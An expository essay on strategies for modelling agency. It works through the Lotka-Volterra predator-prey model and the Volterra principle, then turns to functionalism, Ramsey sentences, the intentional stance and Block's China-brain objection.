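# Theoretical modelling of agents by general laws

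## What theoretical modelling is and which strategies it is contrasted with

Theoretical modelling studies agents by means of general laws. An agent is, roughly, a system that initiates its own interactions with its surroundings. Human beings are the standard example, animals are often included, and some philosophers also include companies, states and machines. A theoretical modeller looks for statements that hold for all agents, such as how a system's aims and its picture of the world lead to what it does, and reasons from these to particular cases. The philosopher Matti Sarkia described the approach in 2021 as one of three strategies for modelling intentional agency, alongside Gricean modelling and analogical modelling. In *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, van Lier (2023) applied all three to artificial agency, meaning agency in systems that people have built.

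One of van Lier's examples comes from quantum computing. Any noise can corrupt a quantum computer's basic units, called qubits, so something has to keep checking them and correcting the errors. In 2022, Convy and colleagues proposed using a recurrent neural network, a learning program suited to signals that unfold over time. They train it on the imperfect signals that real hardware produces, and they want it to correct each error as soon as it detects it. When van Lier wrote, the network had succeeded only in simulations.

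Theoretical modelling is one way to find out what sort of agent, if any, a network is. The modeller asks which general laws the network obeys in common with every other agent, and can ask this without looking inside the network or likening it to a particular thing. In Gricean modelling, the modeller looks inside, as an engineer would, and asks which parts the network has and what each contributes. In modelling by analogy, the modeller asks what the network resembles, such as a laboratory technician or a thermostat.

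### Models as indirect representations

All three are strategies for building models, which modellers use to study the world indirectly. Michael Weisberg, a philosopher of science on whose work Sarkia draws, divides modelling into three stages. The theorist constructs a model, then works out its properties and dynamics, and finally, where appropriate, compares it with something real. A model can describe things that scientists know do not exist, such as the ideal gases, frictionless planes and infinitely large populations that Godfrey-Smith (2009) mentions in *Models and Fictions in Science*.

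A model represents part of the world because someone uses it to do so for a purpose. Giere (2004), in *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, puts this as "S uses X to represent W for purposes P", where S is a scientist or a group of scientists, X the model and W some aspect of the world. The scientist is needed because anything resembles anything else in countless respects, so resemblance alone doesn't make something a model. Giere's motto for this is "No representation without representers." The purpose is needed too, because it affects which model is suitable. A physicist who studies the random jostling of particles in water treats the water as a collection of molecules, while someone studying its flow through pipes does better to treat it as a continuous fluid, though they don't disagree about what water is.

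A model is therefore distinct from its application, a point that *Folk Psychology as a Model* (Godfrey-Smith 2005) develops for everyday talk of beliefs and desires. The model alone doesn't specify what its target is like, or even which system is the target. Its users add those claims, and different users may add different ones. One scientist may use a model only to predict outputs from inputs, while another takes the same model to be an accurate description of the target's inner workings. Similarly, someone can model the error-correcting network as wanting clean qubits and believing that one of them is noisy without claiming that anything inside the network is a want or a belief, and may have no need to make that further claim.

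Van Lier defines a model even more broadly, as any interpretative description that gives access to an entity, a phenomenon or a concept. This allows her to add a fourth strategy, which models the concept of artificial agency itself.

### Building up and looking sideways

Gricean modelling works from the bottom up. Paul Grice, a philosopher known mainly for his work on language, sketched it in the mid-1970s in a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He proposed constructing imaginary creatures, which he called pirots, because he was dissatisfied with studying the mind only by consulting his sense of what one would or would not say about beliefs and desires. The simplest pirots absorb energy without having to move, and others need only change their posture. When sources of energy become less abundant, pirots have to locate them. Pirots much later in the sequence can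 cope with an indefinite variety of surroundings, and Grice thought that these might be the rational ones.

As van Lier reads Grice, the builder of a pirot follows two rules. The builder may give the pirot a psychological capacity only if some behaviour manifests it, and only if it is part of the minimum the pirot needs for the best chance of surviving in the conditions the builder has laid down. The builder then compares the pirot with actual creatures and revises it where it falls short. Many scientists invent simplified agents, but Godfrey-Smith notes that Grice also claims that one understands a concept such as belief best, or perhaps only, through creatures of this kind. Sarkia calls what one gains an engineer's knowledge, because one can see the agent's inner workings and point to what each part does for the behaviour of the whole.

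Grice developed his sequence by reflection alone, but a computer could run it, and Sarkia compares it with simulations such as Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation. Schelling's agents have a mild preference for neighbours of their own type and move about the board until they satisfy it. Strongly segregated neighbourhoods can emerge even though none of the agents has explicitly racist attitudes. A modeller discovers this by running the simulation, and may well be surprised.

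In analogical modelling, one reasons from a familiar kind of agent to a less familiar one on the basis of shared structure. Sound and water waves, for example, are analogous in this way because both lose intensity as they spread, pass around small barriers and rebound from large ones, although water is wet and sound is not. Sarkia adopts from cognitive science a division of such reasoning into four stages. The reasoner brings to mind a well-understood source and a less understood target (retrieval), pairs their elements (mapping), checks whether the correspondence holds (evaluation), and then uses it to draw further conclusions about the target (learning).

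The check is needed because an analogy can mislead, as in an example from the philosopher Mary Hesse that Greif (2019) retells in *Exploring Minds*. Physicists applied the wave theory of sound to light. Sound travels through air, so they needed a counterpart to air and chose the ether. They used their extensive knowledge of how air transmits sound to predict how the ether should transmit light, but the predictions failed. In models of agency, the source of the analogy is often a human being, and Sarkia describes what the modeller brings along as knowledge by acquaintance of familiar kinds of agent.

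### Reasoning down from laws

On Sarkia's definition, a theoretical modeller begins with the laws and regularities of a domain of phenomena and reasons about them without detailed reference to the particular entities in the domain or to the mechanisms that maintain the laws. Sarkia allows coarse or heuristic mention of parts and examples, so a theorist may speak of beliefs and desires without having started to build a pirot. Sarkia also prefers to speak of law-like regularities, which is sensible because many of the statements hold only under idealised conditions. The modeller gains a theoretician's knowledge of abstract generalisations that apply to cases nobody has yet examined.

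A domain, then, is the open-ended class of systems that the modeller wants the laws to cover. A realisation is the physical or computational make-up by which a given system comes to satisfy them. The clearest illustration comes from physics, and Giere uses it. Start with Newton's second law, F = ma, where F is force, m mass and a acceleration. Add a specific condition: the force always pulls the object back towards a resting point, in proportion to its distance x from that point, so that F = −kx, where k measures the stiffness. The two formulas together give an acceleration of −(k/m)x at every moment. An object that accelerates in this way swings back and forth, and each full swing takes the time

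T = 2π√(m/k).

Quadrupling the mass doubles the period, and pulling the object out twice as far before letting go leaves the period unchanged. Both results can be worked out without knowing what the object is. The same model covers a mass hanging from a spring, a pendulum with a small swing, the end of a beam clamped at its other end, and a molecule of two atoms, even though their make-up differs.

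Generality of this sort is one mark of theoretical modelling, though how much a model needs depends on its subject. A model of oscillation has to cover a good part of physics, while a model of intentional agency has to cover only systems one can describe as having representational states, such as beliefs and desires, and as acting on them. More general models are usually less precise or less detailed, a trade-off well known in ecology.

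The terms of such a theory also depend on one another. Newton's laws connect force, mass and acceleration, and within those laws one cannot explain what a force is without the other two. Giere adds that the laws leave open what in the world counts as a force or a mass, so one cannot tell from the laws alone where to look to test them. An agent's desires and beliefs are similarly interdependent. A woman who picks up an umbrella on her way out presumably wants to stay dry if she believes that it may rain, but she may want to get wet if she believes that umbrellas attract rain. A theorist cannot infer either the desire or the belief from her behaviour alone, and so has to introduce the two together.

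Sarkia gives most weight to derivation, which means using mathematics or logic to obtain a claim about a case from the general laws. The period of the oscillator is derived in this way. A derivation can use sentences instead of equations, as long as the conclusion follows. His example from economics shows how derivation differs from building up. In general equilibrium theory, an economist derives the price of a good from regularities of supply and demand, such as that firms maximise profit and that each further unit of a good adds less to the buyer's satisfaction. Another economist might simulate a market of agents who follow rules of thumb, such as picking the most familiar product, and see what price emerges. The two methods may lead to different predictions, which then have to be checked against data.

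Giere denies that scientists deduce a model from general principles. They build it, often using approximations and simplifications, and choose which specific conditions to add. Strict derivation begins only once the model is in place. A failed prediction may then be evidence against an added condition, such as F = −kx, rather than against the general law. This makes it hard to test laws of agency one at a time.

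The term "theoretical model" has also been used for what Sarkia calls analogical modelling. Max Black, writing in the 1960s, called a model "theoretical" when a scientist transfers concepts from a well-explored field to a less explored one. Greif cites his example of Maxwell, who modelled the electrical field on an imaginary incompressible fluid. The two strategies are closely related. Hesse observed that a single equation, Mathieu's, applies both to elliptical membranes and to the movements of a balancing acrobat, which have no visible likeness, and she called the relation between them a formal analogy. A theoretical modeller would say that both fall under one law. The strategies differ in where the reasoning starts. An analogical modeller argues from a case that is already understood to another case, while a theoretical modeller starts from the equation and treats both cases equally as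 instances of it.

### Laws and membership conditions

A law describes how the members of a domain behave, while a membership condition determines which systems are members. Separating members from non-members, here agents from non-agents, is called demarcation.

The oscillator's membership condition is easy to distinguish from its law. The condition is that the restoring force is proportional to the displacement, and the law is that the period equals 2π√(m/k). A pendulum's period lengthens when it swings in a wide arc. Nobody takes this to refute the law, because on a wide swing the force is no longer proportional to the displacement, so the pendulum is outside the law's domain. Giere recommends treating exceptions to scientific laws this way in general. The law is true of the model, and its users state separately where the model applies and how accurately. He prefers this to adding an "other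 things being equal" clause to the law, which tends to leave the law either incomplete or empty.

General laws about agents include both empirical facts and principles that arguably help define mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* lists some of the everyday psychological principles on which Grice relied. One is that if a person desires one thing and believes that a second thing would bring it about, then, other things being equal, the person will desire the second thing. Another is that if a person stares at a coloured surface and then at a white one, the person will, other things being equal, have an after-image. The principle about after-images is an empirical fact, and somebody who never had one would merely be unusual. The principle about desire is arguably part of what makes a state a desire. If a man claimed to want a drink but never, in any circumstances,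 came to want anything that would get him one, we would begin to doubt that he wanted the drink.

If a system breaks such a law, a theorist can call it an agent that is behaving irrationally, in which case the law has an exception, or deny that it is an agent, which saves the law only by definition. Donald Davidson held a view close to the second in the 1970s. He argued that if interpreters cannot find in a creature's behaviour a set of beliefs largely consistent and true by their own standards, they have no reason to count it as having beliefs. Grice's method leaves more room for failure, since a badly equipped pirot that dies out is still a pirot. Theorists who want the laws of agency to have empirical content need to allow for some such failure, because laws that no agent could break predict nothing about agents.

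Van Lier describes the theoretical modelling of artificial agents in three steps: choose a domain, determine its laws and regularities, and see whether existing systems fit. For the laws she turns to Christian List and Philip Pettit, who expect any agent to have three features: states that depict how things are in its environment, states that specify how it requires things to be, and the ability to process both so as to intervene suitably whenever the environment fails to match the specification. Most of this is better described as a condition for counting as an agent than as a set of laws, though the part about intervening is a weak regularity. Someone who knows only that a system has the three features can classify it as an agent and expect it to do something when things are not as it requires, but can't predict which action it will take or how it will weigh one aim against another. A list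 of features can therefore be as general as a body of laws, and leave out mechanisms just as laws do, but still allow a theorist to derive far less.

### One strategy or several

Sarkia does not rank the strategies. He compares philosophers of agency to scientists at the start of an epidemic, who might write equations for its spread, experiment on animals and simulate a population person by person, all in the same month. He sees no reason for philosophers of agency to limit themselves to one method either.

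The three strategies sometimes support the same conclusion, such as the idea that a mind takes in perceptions, operates on internal representations and produces behaviour. This idea fits the analogy between minds and computers, a Gricean story about a simple organism dealing with its surroundings, and everyday generalisations about how the world affects minds and how minds move bodies. Sarkia considers such convergence more compelling than any of the strategies taken alone, although he acknowledges that some philosophers of science doubt whether agreement among models confirms anything. In this case, the three lines of support also may not be independent, because philosophers who follow any of them have probably started from the same commonplace picture of perceiving and acting.

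At other times the strategies compete. Many law-based models require an agent to believe everything that follows logically from its beliefs. No actual agent does this, but modellers adopt the falsehood deliberately, as an idealisation that keeps the model tractable. A Gricean modeller, who adds capacities only when a creature needs them, would impose the requirement only on the most advanced creatures in the sequence. Which approach is right depends largely on whether one wants clean derivations or a believable account of a simpler creature, such as a dog.

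Sarkia argues, however, that the procedure for building a model does not fix the model's content, so we cannot infer a philosopher's conclusions from the strategy. His evidence is the work of Michael Bratman, who has used creature construction more than almost anyone since Grice. In 1987 Bratman argued that intentions are a distinct kind of mental state that cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. In his later work on shared action, he argued that small groups can act together without irreducible "we" intentions. He therefore opposed reduction in one dispute and favoured it in the other, though his method is to build up from simple parts. Bratman is only one author, but a single clear case is enough to show that the procedure does not force the result.

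Presumably the same goes for theoretical modelling. Two theorists can both reason from general laws but write down quite different ones, so the label reveals little about any particular model, whether it covers predators and prey or agents that run on language models. Four questions help in judging each model. What are its laws, and are they laws or only conditions of membership? What can a theorist derive from them? What does one gain from their generality, especially across systems of different make-up? And what does one lose by leaving out the mechanisms and the examples?

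## Predators and prey, a worked example of a law-based model

Sarkia's example of a theoretical model in science is the Lotka-Volterra model, which describes how predators and their prey affect each other's numbers. Alfred Lotka and the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra developed it independently in the mid-1920s. It is not a model of agency, since its predators have no aims or representation of their surroundings, only an effect on the number of prey. But it is short enough to work through completely, and biologists and philosophers have studied its faults for decades.

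### The two equations

Let V be the number of prey (V for victims) and P the number of predators. The model gives the rate at which each number changes:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

The term rV is the growth of the prey without predators, which is exponential at the rate r. The term aVP is the amount of prey the predators eat per unit of time, where a is the share of the prey that one predator takes in that time. It contains the product of the two populations because, as Volterra (1928) reasoned in *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species*, doubling either population doubles the number of encounters. The second equation also includes aVP, as the predators' food, and b is the number of new predators that each unit of prey eaten supports. Without prey, the predators starve at the death rate m.

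Other presentations use other letters. Volterra wrote ε and γ with subscripts, and *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (Räz 2017) uses a single b for the product ba. In Sarkia's summary, V stands for the predators and P for the prey, which can't be right for the equations above, because the predators would then multiply without food and decline whenever they met prey.

A system belongs to the class if it satisfies these equations, just as a system counted as an oscillator if it had the right restoring force. The laws follow from the equations, so they don't depend on anatomical details such as teeth or fins. Volterra expected similar fluctuations in plant parasites that have parasites of their own, and ecologists have applied the model to lynx and hare in Canada.

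### What follows from them

To find where both populations hold steady, factor the equations:

dV/dt = V(r − aP)

dP/dt = P(baV − m)

If neither species is extinct, both brackets have to be zero, so

V* = m/(ab) and P* = r/a.

With r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and m = 0.5, the equilibrium is V* = 0.5/0.05 = 10 and P* = 1/0.1 = 10. At these values, the prey add 10 per unit of time and the predators eat 0.1 × 10 × 10 = 10. The predators turn those 10 prey into 5 new predators and lose 0.5 × 10 = 5, so neither population changes.

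The equilibrium number of prey does not depend on how fast the prey breed. Their growth rate r appears only in the formula for the equilibrium number of predators, so faster breeding raises only the number of predators.

Populations that start away from equilibrium keep cycling. When prey are plentiful, predators multiply and eat the prey down. The predators then starve, the prey recover, and the cycle starts again. Volterra proved this by finding a quantity that stays constant, which in the present notation is abV − m ln V + aP − r ln P, where ln is the natural logarithm. Because it is constant, the two populations follow a closed loop. Small cycles, whatever their size, take about 2π/√(rm), or 8.9 units of time with the numbers above.

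The equilibrium still matters because it also gives the average population sizes over a cycle. Dividing the prey equation by V gives d(ln V)/dt = r − aP. The left side integrates to zero over a full cycle because V ends where it began, so the average of P must be r/a. The same steps applied to the predator equation give an average V of m/(ab).

Now let a fleet catch both species indiscriminately, at a rate of 0.2. The growth rate of the prey falls to r = 0.8 and the death rate of the predators rises to m = 0.7. The new averages are

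V* = 0.7/0.05 = 14 and P* = 0.8/0.1 = 8.

Fishing has left more prey in the sea than before. Predators now die at a higher rate, so they need a denser supply of prey to maintain their numbers, and the slower-growing prey can support fewer of them. Whatever the particular values, any indiscriminate killing that lowers r and raises m increases the average number of prey and reduces the average number of predators, as long as r stays positive. Ecologists now call this the Volterra principle.

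Volterra worked out the fishing rate at which this stops. In the example, a rate of 1 wipes out the predators, and any higher rate eventually wipes out the prey too. The average catch of prey keeps rising towards 30 per unit of time as the rate approaches 1, so a fleet that tracked only its prey catch would get no warning. Volterra also found that both average populations are higher when prey are harder for predators to catch. If a drops from 0.1 to 0.08, both averages rise from 10 to 12.5.

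### The Adriatic fish catches

The zoologist Umberto D'Ancona compiled figures from the fish markets of Trieste, Venice and Fiume (now Rijeka) for 1905 to 1923. Sharks and their relatives made up a larger share of the catch during the First World War, when there was far less fishing in the northern Adriatic, and the share fell again after the war. D'Ancona asked Volterra whether mathematics could explain this.

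In the model, peacetime corresponds to the fished sea, with 14 prey and 8 predators. The war moves the populations towards 10 of each, so the predators' share rises from 36 to 50 per cent, then falls back when the boats return. Volterra published the theory in a long Italian memoir and in a note in *Nature*, *Fluctuations in the Abundance of a Species considered Mathematically* (1926). Sarkia mistakenly dates the episode to the Second World War.

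Volterra considered Darwin a forerunner because Darwin had said that if people in England stopped shooting game and killing vermin for twenty years, there would probably be less game than before.

The catches shifted in the direction the model predicts, and Volterra reports that he and D'Ancona reached their results independently. But D'Ancona had noticed the pattern before Volterra explained it, and market figures record what people landed and sold, which a war can change in many ways. Räz notes that the statistician Egon Pearson, among others, disputed the findings, and calls Volterra's account a "how-possibly explanation". It shows that a very simple mechanism could produce such a shift, but not that this mechanism caused the one in the catches.

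### Which omissions matter

Volterra acknowledged that he treated the number of fish as varying continuously, assumed births happen at every moment although hatching is seasonal, and ignored differences of age and size. The model also leaves out crowding among the prey, limits to a predator's appetite, delays between eating and breeding, other sources of food, and geography.

Some of these omissions matter a great deal for some of the laws. Suppose that the sea can hold at most K prey, so that their growth slows as they approach K:

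dV/dt = rV(1 − V/K) − aVP

With K = 40, the equilibrium without fishing is 10 prey and 7.5 predators. The populations no longer cycle endlessly, because they spiral back to equilibrium after any disturbance. Much smaller changes to the model have the same effect, which is the main mathematical objection to the original. Fishing still favours the prey, moving the equilibrium to 14 prey and 5.2 predators when r = 0.8 and m = 0.7. The Volterra principle therefore holds without the idealisation that produced the law of periodic cycles.

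Comparing models in this way is called robustness analysis. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the ecologist Richard Levins recommended treating the same problem with several models that simplify differently but share a biological assumption, and trusting the results on which they agree. In his phrase, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Weisberg and Reisman applied this method to Volterra's result in *The Robust Volterra Principle* (2008). The principle held when they varied the numbers in the equations, when they changed the equations themselves, for instance by letting predators get full, and finally when they replaced the equations with simulations of individual animals.

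Levins's example of a fragile result is the claim that fast-breeding species have smaller average populations. It follows from a standard growth equation, but adding a term for outside predation can reverse it. Models of food chains with three levels can be even more fragile. The American Institute of Physics reports on one in which small differences in the feeding curves change which species survive, and ecological data are rarely accurate enough to tell such curves apart.

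Räz went a step further than comparing cases and proved the Volterra principle for a whole family of equations:

dV/dt = rVf(V) − p(V)P

dP/dt = p(V)P − mP

Here f describes how the prey's growth per head depends on their number, V, and p describes how much a predator eats (and turns into offspring) when there are V prey. Räz assumes only that, as V increases, f never rises and p always rises. At equilibrium p(V*) = m, so a higher predator death rate m requires more prey. The prey equation makes the ratio of predators to prey equal to rf(V*)/p(V*). Fishing lowers r and raises m. The higher m increases V*, which raises p and doesn't raise f, so the ratio has to fall.

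The proof also shows that the principle can fail where prey grow faster per head as they become more numerous, which is plausible when they are scarce, or where large numbers of prey make hunting harder because they get in the predators' way or are toxic. Weisberg and Reisman required only that more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators, so Räz concludes that their version is false as worded. A further gap remains for models in which predators can get full. The populations in such a model may cycle permanently, and someone would then have to show that their average sizes still equal the equilibrium.

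Agreement among models may not be evidence about real fish. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that if every model in the set is false, a result they share may be false too. Levins replied that he had meant to find the scope of a result, not to confirm it without data. Houkes and Vaesen, in *Robust!*, also warn that the method may have little or no value for evaluating models. Räz's proof gives another reason for doubt, because it shows that the equations Weisberg compared belong to a single family and so were never independent. A theorist can fairly claim only to know which assumptions the principle needs. Fieldworkers can then check whether those assumptions hold in a given sea.

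### Generality, realism and precision

Levins thought ecologists could not avoid simplifying. A faithful model of an ecosystem might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Nobody could solve the equations, and even a solution would mean nothing to a human reader. So modellers who want generality, realism and precision have to give up some of one to get more of the others.

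Fishery biologists often give up generality, measuring what matters for one stock over a few seasons to get testable numbers. Physicists who move into ecology tend to give up realism. Levins's example is their use of Volterra's equations, which they hope will work as frictionless planes do in mechanics. Levins himself preferred to give up precision and assume only that one quantity rises or falls with another. Räz's theorem is of this kind. It covers far more than Volterra's equations do, but a fishery could use it to predict only that the balance will shift towards the prey, not that it will shift to 14 and 8.

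Orzack and Sober denied that the trade-off is unavoidable. Adding the limit K to the prey equation makes the model both more realistic and more general, since the original is the special case in which K is infinite. That seems right about the equations, but somebody now has to measure K, and Levins was writing about what modellers can manage in practice.

Matthewson and Weisberg (2009) give a more exact account of the conflict in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*. They distinguish three relations that are all called tradeoffs. In the first, any gain in one virtue reduces the other. In the second, one virtue can increase while the other stays the same, but both cannot increase together. In the third, both can increase together, but they cannot both reach their maximum. They also distinguish the actual systems that a model fits from the possible ones. Suppose an ecologist narrows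 r from "between 0.5 and 1.5" to "between 0.9 and 1.1". The model now fits fewer possible populations, but if every real population in the area has an r within the narrower range, it fits as many real ones as before. More precision therefore always reduces generality over possible cases, but may not reduce it over actual ones.

Generality has another drawback, which Levins attributed to using a few broad quantities in place of many detailed ones. The capture rate a combines the predator's speed and eyesight, the prey's camouflage and the murkiness of the water, so one equation can describe both sharks and lynxes. But nobody can tell from a = 0.1 why the hunting is poor. Levins concluded that general models need more detailed ones beneath them, each explaining a quantity that the general model takes as given.

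### Simulating the animals one by one

In an agent-based simulation of the same populations, the programmer places individual wolves and sheep on a grid and gives them rules, such as moving at random, eating a sheep on the same square, breeding with a certain probability and dying when food runs out. An "agent" here is just an individual that follows rules. The programmer runs the simulation and counts the animals. This is close to Gricean modelling, since the behaviour of the populations emerges from parts the modeller put in one at a time. Weisberg and Reisman built two models of this general type, with discrete steps and an element of chance. They could add a poison or a hunter by changing the animals' chances of dying and breeding.

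Simulations handle small numbers better than the equations do. If the unfished Lotka-Volterra model starts with 10 prey and 1 predator, the prey fall to about 0.23 before they recover. That is harmless if the unit is a thousand fish, but a real population can't recover from 0.23 of a sheep. In a simulation, the last sheep dies and the wolves soon die out too. Simulations can also easily include distance, age and chance.

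The two equations explain the effect of fishing better than a simulation does, and they were enough to answer D'Ancona's question of why less fishing should favour the sharks. The formula V* = m/(ab) covers every value of m, whereas a simulation gives results only for the settings somebody has tried, and each setting has to be run many times because chance affects the outcome. A programmer who sees the sheep increase after a cull still has to find out which rule was responsible. However, Räz's proof applies only to differential equations and not to a grid of simulated wolves, so the evidence that the principle extends to individual animals comes from running simulations. A manager deciding next year's quota for one bay would probably want a simulation that includes real ages and real fishing grounds.

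## Common-sense functionalism as a theory of agents

Everyday talk contains many general laws about creatures that, unlike Volterra's fish, have aims. For example, damage to the body causes pain, and people who want a beer tend to do things that get them one. Someone who believes that rain would stop the match, and then learns that it is raining, will typically come to believe that the match is off. Philosophers call such commonplaces platitudes, and common-sense functionalism is the view that they jointly define mental states. On this view, a belief is whatever state plays the role that the platitudes describe for belief.

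In their textbook setting out the view, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson compare a mental state to a bank teller. Tellers receive customers, hand over cash and deal with accountants and managers, and anyone who plays that role in the bank is a teller. The platitudes about the mind describe a similar network of relations. Wilfrid Sellars distinguished three kinds of connection in it: the world affects mental states, mental states affect one another, and mental states produce behaviour.

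Behaviourists tried to define each mental state without mentioning others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), they would say that "Amelia is thirsty" means that she would tend to drink if someone offered her water. But a mental state produces a particular behaviour only in combination with other mental states, as the example of the woman with the umbrella showed. Functionalists therefore mention those other states in their definitions. This looks circular, because they seem to explain belief in terms of desire and desire in terms of belief.

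### Three platitudes and a Ramsey sentence

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, uses a detective story to avoid the circle. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and describes at length what each did. The listeners have never heard these names, so they know only what the detective has said about X. Suppose they find that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people. They must then conclude that X is Plum. The detective could have begun "There are three people such that ..." instead and conveyed almost as much. Lewis proposes to treat the names of mental states like the detective's X, Y and Z.

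A theory small enough to work through might consist of three platitudes about fetching a ball:

1. When a ball rolls behind the sofa in a creature's line of sight, this causes the creature to believe that the ball is behind the sofa.
2. The belief that the ball is behind the sofa and a desire for the ball together cause a desire to go behind the sofa.
3. A desire to go behind the sofa causes the creature to go there.

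Join the three with "and". Then replace each name of a mental state with a variable: x for the belief, y for the desire for the ball, and z for the desire to go behind the sofa. The result, T(x, y, z) for short, is:

A ball rolling behind the sofa in the creature's line of sight causes x, x and y together cause z, and z causes the creature to go behind the sofa.

Finally, add that there are such states:

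∃x ∃y ∃z T(x, y, z)

Philosophers call this the Ramsey sentence of the theory, after Frank Ramsey, who introduced the technique. It contains no mental words, yet everything the three platitudes imply about balls, sofas and movements still follows from it.

Lewis gets definitions by adding that exactly one trio of states fits the description, and that the three mental terms name its members. The rolling ball causes the first state, which combines with the second to cause the third, and the third sends the creature behind the sofa. The first state is the belief that the ball is behind the sofa, the second is the desire for the ball, and the third is the desire to go behind the sofa. The definitions are not circular, because Lewis defines all three terms together, using only words for balls, sofas, movements and causes.

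In the toy theory, though, wakefulness fits the description of y just as well as the desire for the ball does. A sleeping dog doesn't form a desire to go anywhere, so being awake also combines with the belief to cause that desire. On Lewis's account, when two trios fit equally well, the names refer to nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" refers to nothing because Mars has two. A fourth platitude, that getting the ball ends the desire for it, rules out wakefulness, which getting the ball does not end. This is why Lewis wants to collect every platitude that is common knowledge. He also allows a few of them to be mistaken, so the names refer to the states that fit best, provided that they fit well enough and no others fit equally well.

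### Laws that are also definitions

These platitudes are both laws about agents and conditions for being one. Lewis thinks that, by the meaning of the words, either pains and beliefs do not exist or most of the platitudes about them are true. Any single platitude can therefore turn out false, so each has some empirical content. But a creature of which most of them were false would have no beliefs or desires, so it would not be an agent, even one with a strange psychology.

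The account also explains how laws come into everyday explanations. Many philosophers of the time held that every explanation needs a law, but "The dog went behind the sofa because it thought the ball was there and wanted it" mentions only facts about one dog. Lewis replies that the statement is true only if the dog has states that occupy the roles of belief and desire, which they can do only if they have lawful connections with behaviour. So the explanation implies that there are laws without stating them.

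If pain is by definition a state that causes wincing, then the law that pain causes wincing is barely informative. In a reply described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Louise Antony and Joseph Levine point out that a state can have effects that its definition leaves out. Psychologists might discover, for example, that pain makes people more resilient. This reply leaves room for empirical laws, but the informative ones are then not among the platitudes. From the three platitudes about the ball, a theorist can derive that a creature that wants the ball will go behind the sofa after seeing it roll there. This is correct but unsurprising, whereas Volterra's conclusion that fishing leaves more prey in the sea surprised people who knew the sea well.

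### A dog and a robot

The platitudes are general. Suppose a neuroscientist examines a dog and finds that x is a pattern of firing that persists after an object goes out of sight, y is a state of the circuits that respond to reward, and z is activity that prepares a movement. An engineer opens a ball-fetching robot and finds that x is a pair of coordinates in memory, y is a flag that stays at 1 until the gripper closes on the ball, and z is a route queued for the motors. Both the dog and the robot satisfy the Ramsey sentence, though they have no relevant parts in common.

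Lewis defines the belief as the state that occupies a certain role. The engineer has found that the stored coordinates occupy that role in the robot, so Lewis would say that the robot's belief is the stored coordinates. By the same reasoning, the dog's belief is a pattern of firing. Many other functionalists prefer to say that the belief is the more abstract property of having some state or other in that role, so that the dog and the robot literally share it. The laws cover both systems on either view. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis calls himself a reductive materialist and says he does not know whether he is a "functionalist", because people disagree so much about the term.

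Philosophers call the possibility of such cases multiple realisability, and it is the main argument for stating laws of agency in terms of roles. It was first used against the theory that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, for instance that pain is the stimulation of nerve fibres called C-fibres. That theory seems to rule out pain in any creature without C-fibres, however similar its behaviour and internal organisation are to ours.

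Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* illustrates the idea with a vending machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In its first state, the machine gives a Coke for a dime and stays in that state. If it receives a nickel, it gives nothing and moves to its second state. In the second state, it gives a Coke for a nickel, or a Coke and a nickel in change for a dime, and then returns to the first state. These rules describe the two states completely, and gears, relays or a clerk behind a panel could realise them.

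The argument is that nobody can think of a physical property shared by every possible machine in the second state and by nothing else. As Block notes, it isn't enough that the machines are made of different materials. Wood and metal can have the same temperature, and temperature is still a physical property, because the molecules in both have the same average kinetic energy.

Some philosophers now doubt that multiple realisation is common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Polger, Lawrence Shapiro and others argue that neuroscientists classify brain states more coarsely than participants in the early debate assumed, so animals with somewhat different brains may share the same brain states. Rosa Cao has suggested that hormones and other features of the body help to fill the functional roles in human beings, which would make exact functional copies in other materials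 harder to build. Functionalists can still appeal to possible creatures, but anyone modelling actual systems has to find out case by case whether they share enough of the functional organisation.

Jaegwon Kim used multiple realisability to argue against philosophers who had relied on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* summarises his argument that physicalists who accept it must either deny that mental types are genuine properties with causal effects or identify them with physical types after all. Kim compared mental types to jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. No number of tests on jadeite would give a geologist reason to expect the same results from nephrite. Similarly, if dogs and robots have nothing relevant in common inside, a thousand observations of dogs may be no evidence about robots. Defenders of general laws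 of agency need to explain why such different systems should obey them.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's account requires less than Lewis's. Taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and history, and what it ought to want, given its needs, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants according to those beliefs. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict in this way that it will take an undefended queen. Predicting the move by studying the program (the design stance) or the electronics (the physical stance) would take far too long during a game.

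For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer. He considers the objection that a lectern would qualify, since we can predict its behaviour perfectly by supposing that it wants to stay where it is and believes it is already there. He replies that this supposition adds nothing to what we could already predict without mentioning beliefs. A chess computer is different because the intentional stance is the only practical way for an opponent to predict its behaviour.

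Unlike Lewis, Dennett doesn't require separate inner states that cause one another in the way the platitudes describe, so a system could pass Dennett's test and fail Lewis's. Agency is also a matter of degree for Dennett, since predictions can be more or less successful. Philosophers who think a system's make-up matters little have applied the intentional stance widely, and List and Pettit apply it even to organised groups of people.

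### Block's nation of radio operators

Block argues that functionalists count too many things as having minds, a fault he calls liberalism. He asks the reader to imagine a body that looks human but has a crew of tiny men in its hollow head. Lights show them what the sense organs detect, buttons work the muscles, and a card on the wall displays the current state. Each man has a single job. One waits until the card reads G and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to M. If the men's jobs together match the table of states and transitions that describes you, the body is functionally equivalent to you.

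In the better-known version, the government of China gives a billion citizens two-way radios for an hour. The citizens do the jobs the men did in the other version, and satellites display the state instead of the card. Functionalists have to say that the whole system has the same mental states as you, including your pains. Block finds this absurd.

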